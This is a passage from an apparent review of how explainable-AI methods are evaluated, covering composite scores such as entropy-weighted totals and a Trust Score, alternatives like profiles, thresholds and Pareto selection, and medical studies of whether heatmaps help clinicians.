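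Another, simpler reason may be that a model that depends on one small square is easy to explain, because removing that square changes the output at once. A model that uses the shape of a whole garment draws on many pixels, so perhaps no ranking of them would produce such a sharp drop. Comparing two models' fidelity scores therefore compares more than the quality of their explanations.

These results come from artificial images, and the pattern was less clear for a second type of network, whose fidelity scores improved more often. The accuracy gains are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the training strength for each approach that gave the highest accuracy on images with random clues, then reported the accuracy on those same images.

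## Can the criteria be combined into one score?

Several research groups have combined the criteria into a composite score, a weighted sum of separate scores. It is very unclear whether a higher total means a better explanation. In the broadest attempt, most of the weight can go to how tidy a heatmap looks. Another composite score rises when an explanation names features that barely affect the prediction.

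Buyers have good reasons to want a single score. If a hospital is choosing between two heatmap systems, and one is more faithful while the other is more stable, it has to decide how much each quality counts. A committee that reads separate scores also weighs them, but may never say how. With a combined score, the hospital can publish its weights before the bids arrive, and the losing company can challenge them afterwards.

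### A score with five parts

Islam and colleagues score heatmaps on five criteria, each on a scale that goes up to 5:

| Criterion | How the framework measures it |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Change in the predicted probability when the top 10% of pixels are set to zero, divided by the largest change observed |
| Interpretability | 40% concentration in a few pixels, 40% concentration in one connected region, 20% contrast |
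| Robustness | Average cosine similarity between the heatmap and those for 20 slightly noisy copies of the image |
| Fairness | 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between groups' explanations |
| Completeness | A coverage ratio, based on removing features |

Fidelity and completeness both depend on what happens when features are removed, so the total partly counts the same quality twice.

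The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on five tasks: classifying brain tumours in MRI scans, detecting potato leaf diseases, finding prohibited items in security images, telling men from women in photographs, and detecting sunglasses. They compared existing explanation methods with their own, Perturbation-Gradient Consensus Attribution (PGCA). PGCA hides parts of the image to test which ones affect the network's output, and combines the resulting map with a heatmap from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. It strengthens the areas where the two maps agree, then smooths the combined map and increases its contrast.

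PGCA had the highest average scores for fidelity (2.22), interpretability (3.89) and fairness (4.95). Its lead on interpretability comes partly from how it processes its maps. Smoothing a map tends to join its bright areas into one region, and the interpretability score is higher for maps with connected regions and contrast. This processing could raise the score even if the map highlighted the wrong part of the image.

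The robustness scores all lie between 4.87 and 5.00, so they barely distinguish the methods. This may be partly because the framework's heatmaps contain no negative values, which raises cosine similarity. Two maps filled with unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75, or a score of 3.75 out of 5.

The paper defines fairness over demographic groups, but its experiments compare the model's predicted classes, such as types of tumour. Pituitary tumours grow at the base of the brain and gliomas usually grow elsewhere, so faithful heatmaps for the two should differ, but the metric treats this difference as unfairness. In the gender task, the classes are also demographic groups, but the metric still tests whether the explanations are similar, not whether they are equally accurate.

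### How the weights favour criteria with widely spread scores

In July 2025, an earlier version of the paper used a simple weighted average. Each method received a mark from 1 to 5 on every criterion, and each field of application had fixed weights. The healthcare weights were 25% for fidelity, 30% for interpretability, 10% for robustness, 10% for fairness and 25% for completeness. An explanation method with marks of 4, 5, 3, 4 and 4 therefore scored

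0.25·4 + 0.30·5 + 0.10·3 + 0.10·4 + 0.25·4 = 4.20

The current version multiplies these expert weights by a second set, calculated from the scores themselves. For each criterion, the calculation is

p = one method's score ÷ the sum of all the methods' scores

E = −(1/ln m) · Σ p·ln p

entropy weight = (1 − E) ÷ the sum of (1 − E) over all the criteria

where m is the number of methods. If every method has the same score on a criterion, E is 1 and the weight is 0. For modest differences, the weight grows roughly with the square of the spread relative to the average score, so a criterion with three times the relative spread gets about nine times the weight.

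A criterion on which all methods tie can't help anyone choose between them. This is the usual argument for entropy weighting, but an ordinary weighted average already keeps such a criterion from affecting the ranking, because equal scores add the same amount to every total. Entropy weighting also hides shared failures. If every method scored 1 out of 5 for robustness, robustness would get no weight, and the totals wouldn't show that all the explanations were unstable.

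Entropy weights also depend on which methods are in the comparison. In this invented example, the two criteria have equal expert weights:

| Method | Fidelity | Interpretability | Total when only A and B compete | Total when C joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.60 | 3.05 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.32 | 3.76 |
| C | 3.5 | 1.0 | – | 1.14 |

When only A and B are compared, interpretability gets 40% of the weight and A wins. Adding C, which scores poorly on interpretability, widens the spread of scores on that criterion. This raises the criterion's weight to 95%, and B wins. In a hospital's tender, one company could lose to another because a third submitted a bad product.

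Applying the formula to the average scores of Islam and colleagues over all five tasks gives these weights:

| Criterion | Expert weight for healthcare | Entropy weight | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 25% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Interpretability | 30% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Robustness | 10% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Fairness | 10% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Completeness | 25% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

For interpretability, the calculation is 30 × 85.5 = 2,565, which is 89.3% of the five products' total of 2,873. The experts gave fidelity almost as much weight as interpretability, but after the adjustment it counts for about one-eighteenth as much.

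The paper computes its composite scores separately for each domain, so these pooled weights only illustrate how the formula behaves and were not used to calculate any published total.

### LIME's rise from last to first

PGCA leads on three of the five criteria overall, but LIME has the highest composite score in healthcare, at 4.70 against PGCA's 4.32. Islam and colleagues attribute this to the weight that healthcare gives to fidelity, but fidelity has the same 25% expert weight in security, so that weight can't explain why healthcare differs.

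The pooled weights don't explain LIME's lead either. If interpretability had 89.3% of the weight, LIME would need an interpretability score of at least 4.66 to reach 4.70, even with full marks on everything else, but no method averaged above 3.89 across the five tasks. The healthcare weights were therefore probably quite different. If so, a total of 4.70 in healthcare would reflect a different mix of qualities from the same total in agriculture.

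In the July 2025 version, LIME scored 3.2 for healthcare, the lowest of the five entries. The highest score, 4.5, went to the "proposed framework", although a framework for evaluating explanations is not an explanation method. That version also gave scores for finance, though its experiments used images of brains, leaves, prohibited items and faces. The scores aren't comparable between versions because the scoring system changed, but a hospital relying on the totals would have rejected LIME under one version and chosen it under the other.

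The researchers varied the expert weights at random to test how much the ranking depends on them. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, and found an average of at least 0.88. This is only slightly reassuring if the entropy weights within each domain are as lopsided as the pooled ones, because tripling the expert weight for robustness from 10 to 30 would raise its combined weight from 0.1% to only 0.4%.

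The paper also reports that the composite's ranking matched expert rankings perfectly in four of the five domains. It doesn't describe the experts behind those rankings, and it declares that the research involved no human participants, so the agreement is not evidence that the composite reflects what doctors or security officers value. The paper also attributes its baseline ratings of the criteria, such as 8.0 out of 10 for fidelity and 6.0 for robustness, to "structured expert elicitation".

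### A Trust Score with a reversed formula

In August 2026, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues proposed a simpler composite in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. Their Trust Score is a weighted average of robustness and fidelity, with equal weights by default. They tested it on models that predict the severity of chronic malnutrition in Madagascar, using 253 records with 83 features each.

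Robustness is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between an explanation and the explanations of ten noisy copies of the input. Fidelity is based on replacing the top k features with their average values:

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top k features)| / |f(x)|

The paper says that a value near 1 means the top features noticeably affect the prediction, but its formula gives a value near 1 when they barely affect it. In the toy risk model, for the patient with all three features, setting x3 to 0 lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.6, so naming x3 as the top feature scores 0.75. Setting x1 to 0 doesn't change the risk, so naming x1 gets a higher score of 1.

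The error changes which method wins. These are the results for the study's original neural network, with the last column using the size of the change itself as fidelity:

| Method | Robustness | Fidelity as published | Published Trust Score | Trust Score with fidelity reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.465 |
| LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.427 |

Replacing LIME's top three features changed this network's output by only 1.6% on average. Ralinirina and colleagues take the resulting fidelity of 0.984 as evidence that the three features are "genuinely important" to the network.

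For XGBoost, a type of boosted-tree model, SHAP's fidelity was 0.620 whether the researchers replaced 3 of the 83 features or 82, and LIME's was almost the same. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence. Fidelity makes up half of the Trust Score, so that half couldn't distinguish the two methods, and nearly all the difference between SHAP's score (0.799) and LIME's (0.640) came from robustness.

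SHAP's robustness on this model, 0.978, was the highest in the study, but some of its explanations were empty, giving every feature an importance of zero. The divergence can't be calculated for an empty explanation, so the researchers added a tiny constant to each value, which turns an empty explanation into equal shares for all the features. An explanation that is still empty after noise is added to the input therefore counts as perfectly robust.

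The study is useful as an audit because it reports robustness and fidelity separately, which revealed the flat fidelity scores. It acknowledges that combining the two "inevitably loses nuance". It suggests giving more weight to stability when explanations are for non-technical staff, and to fidelity when a regulator needs an accurate account of the model.

### Choosing a common scale

Adding scores also requires putting them on the same scale, which affects their weights even when nobody intends it to. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, measured fidelity, robustness and complexity on 32 datasets. Their complexity metric runs from 0 to the natural logarithm of the number of features, so its maximum is 1.4 for a dataset with 4 features and 7.5 for one with 1,776. Their robustness metrics have no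 upper limit, so a sum of the raw values would mean little.

A common way to put criteria on the same scale is to set the worst method's score to 0 and the best method's to 1. Islam and colleagues' robustness scores of 4.87 and 5.00 would then become 0 and 1, so a trivial difference would count as much as the gap between the best and worst methods on any other criterion with the same weight. With entropy weighting, the same difference would have almost no effect on the combined score.

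In their proofs, Shanklin and colleagues treat two versions of a fidelity metric as equivalent if one only stretches or shifts the other's scores, because both rank explanations in the same order. That is reasonable for a metric used alone, but in a weighted sum, doubling the range of the fidelity scores has the same effect on the ranking as doubling fidelity's weight. The total also depends on which of the conflicting fidelity metrics is used.

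Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, use a composite score to decide how much each explanation contributes to a blended ranking of the features. The composite combines the explanation's scores on fidelity, stability and complexity. The explanations come from LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which explains a prediction with a short if–then rule.

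One of the two scoring methods they recommend, TOPSIS, imagines an ideal candidate with the best score on every criterion and another with the worst. A real candidate's score is

distance from the worst ÷ (distance from the worst + distance from the best)

Their main aim is for the blend not to score worst on any metric. This is a modest goal, since an explanation could be second-worst on every metric and still meet it.

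The complexity formula, one of the three metrics in the composite, uses only the number of features and their ranks. Unless features tie, the ranks are always 1, 2, 3 and so on in some order, so every explanation with the same number of features gets the same complexity score. The composite may therefore often balance only the other two criteria.

### When strengths hide a failure

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, base their weights on the EU's AI Act instead of experts' preferences. They give a weight of 1 to properties they judge mandatory under the Act, 0.75 to preferable ones and 0.5 to partial requirements. Before scoring, they exclude methods that give the wrong kind of explanation, such as those that describe only a model's overall behaviour when the law requires an explanation of one decision.

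They rated each method from 1 to 5 by reviewing the literature, without running new tests. ChatGPT produced the first set of ratings, all of which the researchers then changed. For the article on explaining individual decisions, three methods came out as follows:

| Property | Requirement | SHAP | Anchors | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes no irrelevant features | Mandatory | 5 | 4 | 4 |
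| Leaves out no relevant features | Mandatory | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Stable under small changes | Mandatory | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard to manipulate | Partial | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Brief | Mandatory | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Composite | | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Anchors ranks above RuleSHAP, which explains a model with rules chosen using SHAP values, even though Anchors has the lowest possible rating on stability, a mandatory property. Its brevity makes up for that rating. Any weighted sum can let a strength offset a weakness in this way, and whether that is acceptable depends on the use. A slightly longer explanation may be acceptable if it has better fidelity, but a short one doesn't help a rejected loan applicant who would get a different reason after every run.

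The gap between Anchors and RuleSHAP is 0.011, and one point on the brevity rating changes the total by 0.067, so giving Anchors 4 for brevity would put it behind RuleSHAP. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights to see how the scores for each property changed and found that the rankings held, but they didn't vary the ratings in that analysis.

### Reporting a profile instead

The simplest alternative is to report each criterion separately, as a profile. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) scored six explanation methods on five language models. LIME best matched the words that people had marked as important. A method that displays the model's attention weights was the most robust, and layer-wise relevance propagation was best on contrastivity, or how explanations differ between classes. A combined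 score would have ranked one of these methods first, depending on how the criteria were weighted.

A profile can also show when a difference between methods is too small to matter. Saifullah and colleagues ranked 13 methods for each combination of dataset and model, averaged the ranks, and tested which differences were statistically significant. Kernel SHAP ranked above Integrated Gradients on additive completeness, for example, but the difference was not significant. Only a few methods did consistently well on all the criteria.

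These joint evaluations, with or without a composite, cover different sets of criteria:

| Study | Criteria | Composite? |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | Fidelity, coverage, robustness, interpretability, similarity between classes | Yes |
| Ralinirina and colleagues | Fidelity, robustness | Yes |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Fidelity, robustness, complexity | Yes, to blend explanations |
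| Saifullah and colleagues | Fidelity, additive completeness, robustness, complexity | No |
| Pereira and colleagues | Fidelity, robustness, complexity | No |
| Mersha and colleagues | Plausibility, robustness, consistency, contrastivity | No |

None of the six aims to test whether explanations are equally accurate for different groups of people. Readers can at least see that omission in a profile, because the profile has no column for that criterion.

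### Minimum thresholds and methods that no other beats

A buyer still has to choose between profiles, and can narrow the field by setting a minimum for each criterion, so that a strength can't make up for a serious weakness. With a minimum rating of 3 on every mandatory property in the AI Act example, Anchors would fail, and SHAP and RuleSHAP would pass. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that legal and technical teams could agree on minimum levels for each property before selecting a method.

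Somebody has to justify those minimums, and few metrics have a recognized pass mark. Thresholds also let a tiny difference in score decide whether a method passes. A method whose true score is exactly at the threshold will pass about half the time because of measurement error alone, so a buyer needs to know how precise each score is.

Another approach is to remove only the dominated methods. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining methods are called Pareto-optimal, and choosing one over another always means accepting a worse result on some criterion. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies this idea to the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and leaves the choice to the user instead of optimizing one weighted combination.

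Of the three methods above, this approach removes RuleSHAP, because SHAP is at least as good on every property, and keeps Anchors, because its explanations are briefer than those of the other two. The thresholds do the reverse, so a method can be Pareto-optimal because it excels on one property, even if it is unacceptable on another.

The list of Pareto-optimal methods also grows quickly as criteria are added. If ten methods had unrelated random scores, about three would be Pareto-optimal with two criteria, and about eight with five. With many criteria, the approach may rule out very few methods.

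The two approaches work better in sequence. A hospital could apply its minimums first and then discard any remaining method that another one dominates, which in this example leaves only SHAP. If several methods remained, the hospital could choose between them with a weighted total, using weights and scales it had fixed before seeing the results. Because the minimums come first, a high total could no longer lead the hospital to choose an unacceptable method.

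Minimums also handle explanation fairness better than a score for how similar fidelity is across groups. The hospital could require explanations to meet the fidelity threshold separately for men, for women, and for any other group with enough patients to test. Explanations that were equally poor for both sexes would then fail, whereas a composite that measured only the gap between groups would give them the top score for fairness.

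## What happens when explanations are tested in medicine?

Hospitals have few medical studies on which to base minimum scores for explanations. Researchers in medical imaging usually check whether a heatmap looks right, but rarely whether it reflects the model. Trials with doctors suggest that heatmaps add little to the benefit of seeing the AI's prediction, though most of these trials are small.

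### What medical studies test

*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 124 studies of explainable AI in medical imaging from 2019 to 2024. Only 10 formally evaluated their explanations with defined metrics, and even this count is generous, because for two of them the review lists only accuracy together with precision or AUC (the chance that a model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one). These metrics measure the model's predictions, so they would be the same even if the heatmaps offered as explanations were random.

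Dentistry has a more detailed count. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, examined 61 studies, most of which used Grad-CAM:

| What the researchers tested | Studies (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Whether the explanation marked a sensible place, by any method | 56 |
| The same, using a formal comparison with marked regions | 6 |
| How people read cases or outputs, in a structured study | 16 |
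| Usability | 3 |
| Clinicians' trust | 1 |
| Fidelity | 0 |

The count of zero depends partly on the definition of a fidelity test. Two studies used ablation, which removes something and measures the effect, but Al-Hammad and colleagues did not count this as testing fidelity. Counting those two would still leave at least 59 studies without a fidelity test.

Fairness gets less attention than explainability. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026) collected 24 studies that addressed explainability, fairness, privacy or a similar concern in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. Most covered explainability, but only one of the 24 evaluated explanations with clinicians, and only three covered fairness. In one of the fairness studies, a model that outlines skin lesions scored 0.904 for light skin and 0.744 for dark skin, where 1 is perfect overlap with the reference outline. All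 three compared the quality of the model's output between groups, but none tested whether the quality of explanations also differed.

### A framework from scientists at the US regulator

Miguel Lago and three colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wrote *Evaluating Explainability* to give manufacturers and regulators a common way to report on explanations. It represents their own views and is not FDA policy. They propose a scorecard that describes the explanation method, its intended users and its known failures, and then reports on four criteria in a fixed order:

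| Criterion | What it measures | Suggested tests |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (robustness) | Whether the explanation stays similar when the image changes slightly | Compare heatmaps before and after adding noise or rotating the image |
| Plausibility | Whether it matches what an expert would mark | Overlap or correlation with expert markings |
| Fidelity | Whether it reflects how the model works | Scramble the model's parameters, remove features, or explain a transparent model |
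| Usefulness | Whether it helps clinicians with a task | Compare their performance or speed with and without it |

One of the metrics is intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It is strict, since a heatmap that marks a square of the right size but half a width too far to one side scores only 1/3.

The case study used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was and could simulate the same breast at several radiation doses, which would be unethical with patients. They trained a detector on fatty breasts with lesions 7 mm in radius, then tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes.

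The researchers compared two kinds of heatmap. Eigen CAM shows the main pattern in the network's internal maps, while Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records the effect. The heatmaps varied noticeably with the radiation dose and with rotation, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM scored higher on both plausibility and fidelity. They did not test usefulness, and they set no pass marks, arguing that each application needs its own.

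The framework covers fidelity and robustness but omits completeness and explanation fairness. The synthetic dataset would have allowed a fairness test, because it includes breasts of different densities and the detector performed worst on the densest. Comparing heatmap quality across densities would have shown whether the explanations were also worse for denser breasts, as Jaheen's unadjusted results suggest they are on real mammograms.

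The order of the tests is also questionable, because an explanation must be judged plausible before anyone tests its fidelity. The article describes a flawed classifier that relies on patient information in the background of an image. Under the proposed order, a hospital could discard a faithful heatmap as implausible because it highlights this information, and never learn that the classifier was flawed.

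One of the fidelity examples is hard to accept. The researchers removed the part of the image that the heatmap marked as most important and ran the model again. The prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot, which they took as a sign of higher fidelity. In a perturbation test, this result would indicate lower fidelity, because removing the most important part of the image should change the prediction.

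### Do explanations misrepresent the model in most cases?

*Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 67 studies in radiology, pathology and ophthalmology. It reports that post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is trained, "misrepresent model reasoning in 55–68% of cases".

The pooled fidelity scores are correlations between the importance an explanation gives to image regions and the change in the prediction when those regions are masked. A correlation can't be converted into a share of wrong explanations. Subtracting the scores from 1 doesn't produce the published range either:

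| Method | Pooled fidelity (95% confidence interval) | 1 minus fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 19% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.54 (0.51–0.57) | 46% |
| SHAP | 0.38 (0.35–0.41) | 62% |

Singh and colleagues also contradict their own result for LIME, writing elsewhere in the article that LIME and SHAP both achieve only 30–40% fidelity.

It is unclear how the review put different fidelity measures on one scale. It describes a single masking protocol and attributes it to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but the cited paper proposed the Lipschitz estimate, a measure of robustness. The review does not explain how other measures were converted into correlations, and it lists the lack of standard fidelity protocols among its limitations. Its table of fidelity scores includes all 67 studies (23, 19 and 25 in the three fields), even though a study could qualify by reporting only robustness or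 model performance and needed to use only one of the three methods.

The studies' results differed widely, and by the usual measure more than 75% of the variation reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The confidence intervals are also odd. For LIME, the interval for the 19 pathology studies is identical to the one for all 67 studies, which would normally be much narrower because it draws on more than three times as many studies.

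Even with perfect pooling, a masking test would favour LIME over SHAP, because LIME gets its attributions by greying out patches of the image, which is close to what the test does. SHAP measures something else. In the toy risk model, removing each feature on its own lowers the risk by 0, 0 and 0.2, while the Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. The correlation between these two lists is −1, the worst possible score, although the Shapley values are correct.

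The figures therefore can't show that most explanations misrepresent the model, though they are compatible with the weaker claim that SHAP's attributions often don't predict the effect of masking a region. Kernel SHAP's low fidelity ranks on images in LATEC are better evidence for the weaker claim, because Klein and colleagues ran every method through the same tests.

### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

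The best-known medical benchmark for heatmaps measures how well they mark the site of disease. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. Other radiologists marked the same images to show how closely people agree. Grad-CAM generally located disease best of the seven, but all the methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

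Results also depend on the heatmap method. In the lung-nodule studies that Fayaz and colleagues reviewed, Grad-CAM++ maps overlapped with radiologists' markings by 73%, compared with 41% for ordinary Grad-CAM.

Saporta's benchmark gives doctors good reason not to use a heatmap to find the edge of a lesion. But localization is a form of plausibility, or agreement with human judgment, so the benchmark can't measure how accurately the heatmaps describe the networks.

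### Do explanations improve doctors' decisions?

One hope for explanations is that they will expose a model that relies on the wrong evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the likely cause. Every clinician saw some predictions from a standard AI model and some from a deliberately biased one, and the researchers chose at random which clinicians also saw heatmaps. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

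| AI prediction | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good, and the heatmaps did not reliably prevent that harm. The improvement of about 2 points with heatmaps was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, brought together 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. About two-thirds of the studies (33) had ten participants or fewer. The reviewers rated 31 as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low (one more than the number of studies). They automatically rated a study as high-risk if it had fewer than ten clinicians. The results were much better for opinions than for safety:

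| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians find the explanation useful | 22 | 91% |
| Clinicians understand it | 33 | 76% |
| Clinicians trust the AI more | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions improve | 34 | 68% |
| Clinicians avoid following wrong predictions | 6 | 33% |

The 68% figure for diagnostic decisions overstates the benefit of explanations. Ud Din and colleagues count a study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) as a positive result because neurosurgeons' accuracy in grading brain tumours rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. But the neurosurgeons reached 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone. Adding a SmoothGrad heatmap raised accuracy by another 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 scans each, this was about 7 more correct answers out of 875. When the heatmap led a neurosurgeon to change a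 decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare an AI prediction shown with the explanation to the same prediction shown alone. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) describes such a comparison. Clinicians tried to recognize genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces, first unaided and then with AI. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw heatmaps and scores for regions of the face.

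More detailed explanations can make decisions worse. Ud Din and colleagues report that Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians AI advice about breast cancer with increasing amounts of detail, including confidence scores and maps of the tumour's location. Accuracy was lower with the detailed explanations than with the simplest advice. The clinicians also found the detailed explanations harder to understand, and their trust did not change.

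Several studies found that explanations did not stop doctors from following an AI's mistakes. Bergomi and colleagues (2025) reported that ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even though some of its predictions were deliberately wrong. In a larger experiment from 2023, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result concerns how people react to heatmaps rather than any particular method of generating them.

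Other evidence is more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found 11 that reported trust in line with the AI's competence. One of these 11 deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, and clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. In 3 of the 11, however, some clinicians relied too much on the AI, especially when the explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

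Only four of the studies in Ud Din's review took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one from 2020, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of patients with possible COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. In another, from 2025, explainable AI improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. Neither result shows the effect of the explanation alone, because the prediction and the explanation were given together.

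Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases or an altered image that would have received a different diagnosis. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which 118 participants preferred altered images to LIME and another heatmap method. The reported benefits were in understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, although Ud Din and colleagues count them among the 861 clinicians in their review. The studies of doctors were smaller. In a 2024 study of 16 clinicians, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. A 2025 study of ten clinicians also reported better accuracy when they were shown evidence for and against each diagnosis.

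### Do better scores lead to better decisions?

Medical studies rarely measure both an explanation's fidelity and its effect on doctors, so there is little evidence that one predicts the other. Dentistry has no such evidence, because none of the 61 studies tested fidelity, though 16 involved readers. Ud Din and colleagues also did not include fidelity among the six outcomes they tracked.

There is slightly more evidence on localization. Ten radiologists who looked for prostate lesions on MRI scans rated several heatmap methods poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. A companion study found that heatmaps did not improve detection. In a separate study, seven radiologists did better with explanations that referred to medical concepts. Poor localization may explain the difference, but the AI systems and the kinds of explanation also differed.

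Surveying doctors is not enough to evaluate an explanation, because they can rate it highly without having understood much of it. A study of 27 ophthalmologists compared how well they thought they understood six kinds of AI output with how well they actually did, and many overestimated their understanding.

The FDA scientists assume in their framework that scores for consistency, plausibility and fidelity can screen out explanations that would not help clinicians. To test that assumption, researchers could show doctors the same AI predictions, some of them wrong, with either high-fidelity or low-fidelity explanations, and compare the diagnoses. Even if fidelity made no difference to the doctors' decisions, it would still matter to developers and auditors who want to know how the model works.

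### Does clinical AI need explanations, or only proof that it works?

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes the best-known case against relying on explanations. It is an opinion essay, although Singh and colleagues describe it as a landmark study of physicians' behaviour. It argues that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions to doctors or patients, and that hospitals should rely on thorough testing of the model instead. Medicine already works this way in part, since doctors prescribe some drugs that trials have shown to help even though their mechanism is unclear.

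Testing a model can also reveal its faults without any explanation of its decisions. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) describe a project that collected 5,478 prostate MRI studies from 13 European centres. When researchers trained a model on scans from one manufacturer or protocol and tested it on others, its AUC fell by 0.05 on average. A hospital could find such a drop by testing the model on scans from its own scanner.

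Borra and colleagues nevertheless argue that doctors need explanations. A model can be right for the wrong reason, for example because it has learned to recognize a hospital's equipment instead of a disease. Doctors are also responsible for their decisions, and they can't justify or challenge a recommendation they don't understand. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026), Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues also call explainability a "required complement" to validation, but they accept that explanations may not fully reflect how a model works and can mislead people.

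Their case has some force, because a test measures performance only on the patients and equipment included in it, and both can change afterwards. A doctor also has to decide about one patient, for whom the average result may be a poor guide. But an explanation can only solve these problems if it is faithful to the model and the doctor can use it to recognize the model's mistakes. The trial with the biased model suggests that many doctors can't, at least from a heatmap.

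Explanations can help developers more than doctors to catch models that are right for the wrong reason. A developer can look at thousands of heatmaps, notice that many highlight a hospital's label, remove the label and measure the effect. The developer only needs the heatmaps for ideas about what to test. A doctor with one patient and a few minutes can't run that experiment.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed a different solution: using models simple enough to understand directly. Such a model is its own explanation, so fidelity is guaranteed. Singh and colleagues recommend these models for high-risk decisions, although they estimate that their AUC is about 0.06 lower than that of opaque models. This means the simpler model would give the healthy patient the higher score in about 6 more out of every 100 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The estimate comes from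 31 of the 67 studies in their meta-analysis, so it also deserves some caution.

Both sides want doctors to follow good advice and reject bad advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) calls this calibrated reliance and points out that ignoring a correct prediction can harm a patient as much as accepting a wrong one. The review recommends telling users about a system's intended use, limits, uncertainty and supporting evidence, none of which requires a heatmap.

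Trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) notes that good explanations may partly make up for the trust an AI system loses by being unreliable. That would be a concern for hospitals, because doctors should trust an unreliable system less. A supplier needs to prove that its system performs well, whether or not the system explains its decisions. If the supplier claims that the explanations help doctors, it should also have to show that doctors make better decisions with them than with the prediction alone.

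## How are explanations judged in driving and aviation?

Some recent driving models write a reason, such as "slow down for the red traffic light", and also plan a path, so engineers can test whether the two match. This check is rarely possible in medicine. In tests from 2026, the path often did not match the reason, and changing the reason often had little effect on the path. There is much less evidence for aviation, where the European regulator is still writing its requirements.

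### Who uses an explanation, and how soon

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024) reviews the field and identifies five roles for explanations. Engineers can build a planner whose steps people can follow (interpretable design) or train a simpler model to imitate an opaque one (a surrogate). They can use explanations to test a model before release (validation) or to check it on the road (monitoring). A developer or passenger can also get extra information, such as a heatmap (auxiliary explanations).

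The most important criterion depends on who is using the explanation and when:

| User | Time available | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer before release | Days or weeks | Fidelity and robustness over many scenes |
| Driver or pilot | Seconds | A short, correct reason that helps them decide whether to take over |
| Monitoring software | A fraction of a second | Finding mismatches without too many false alarms |
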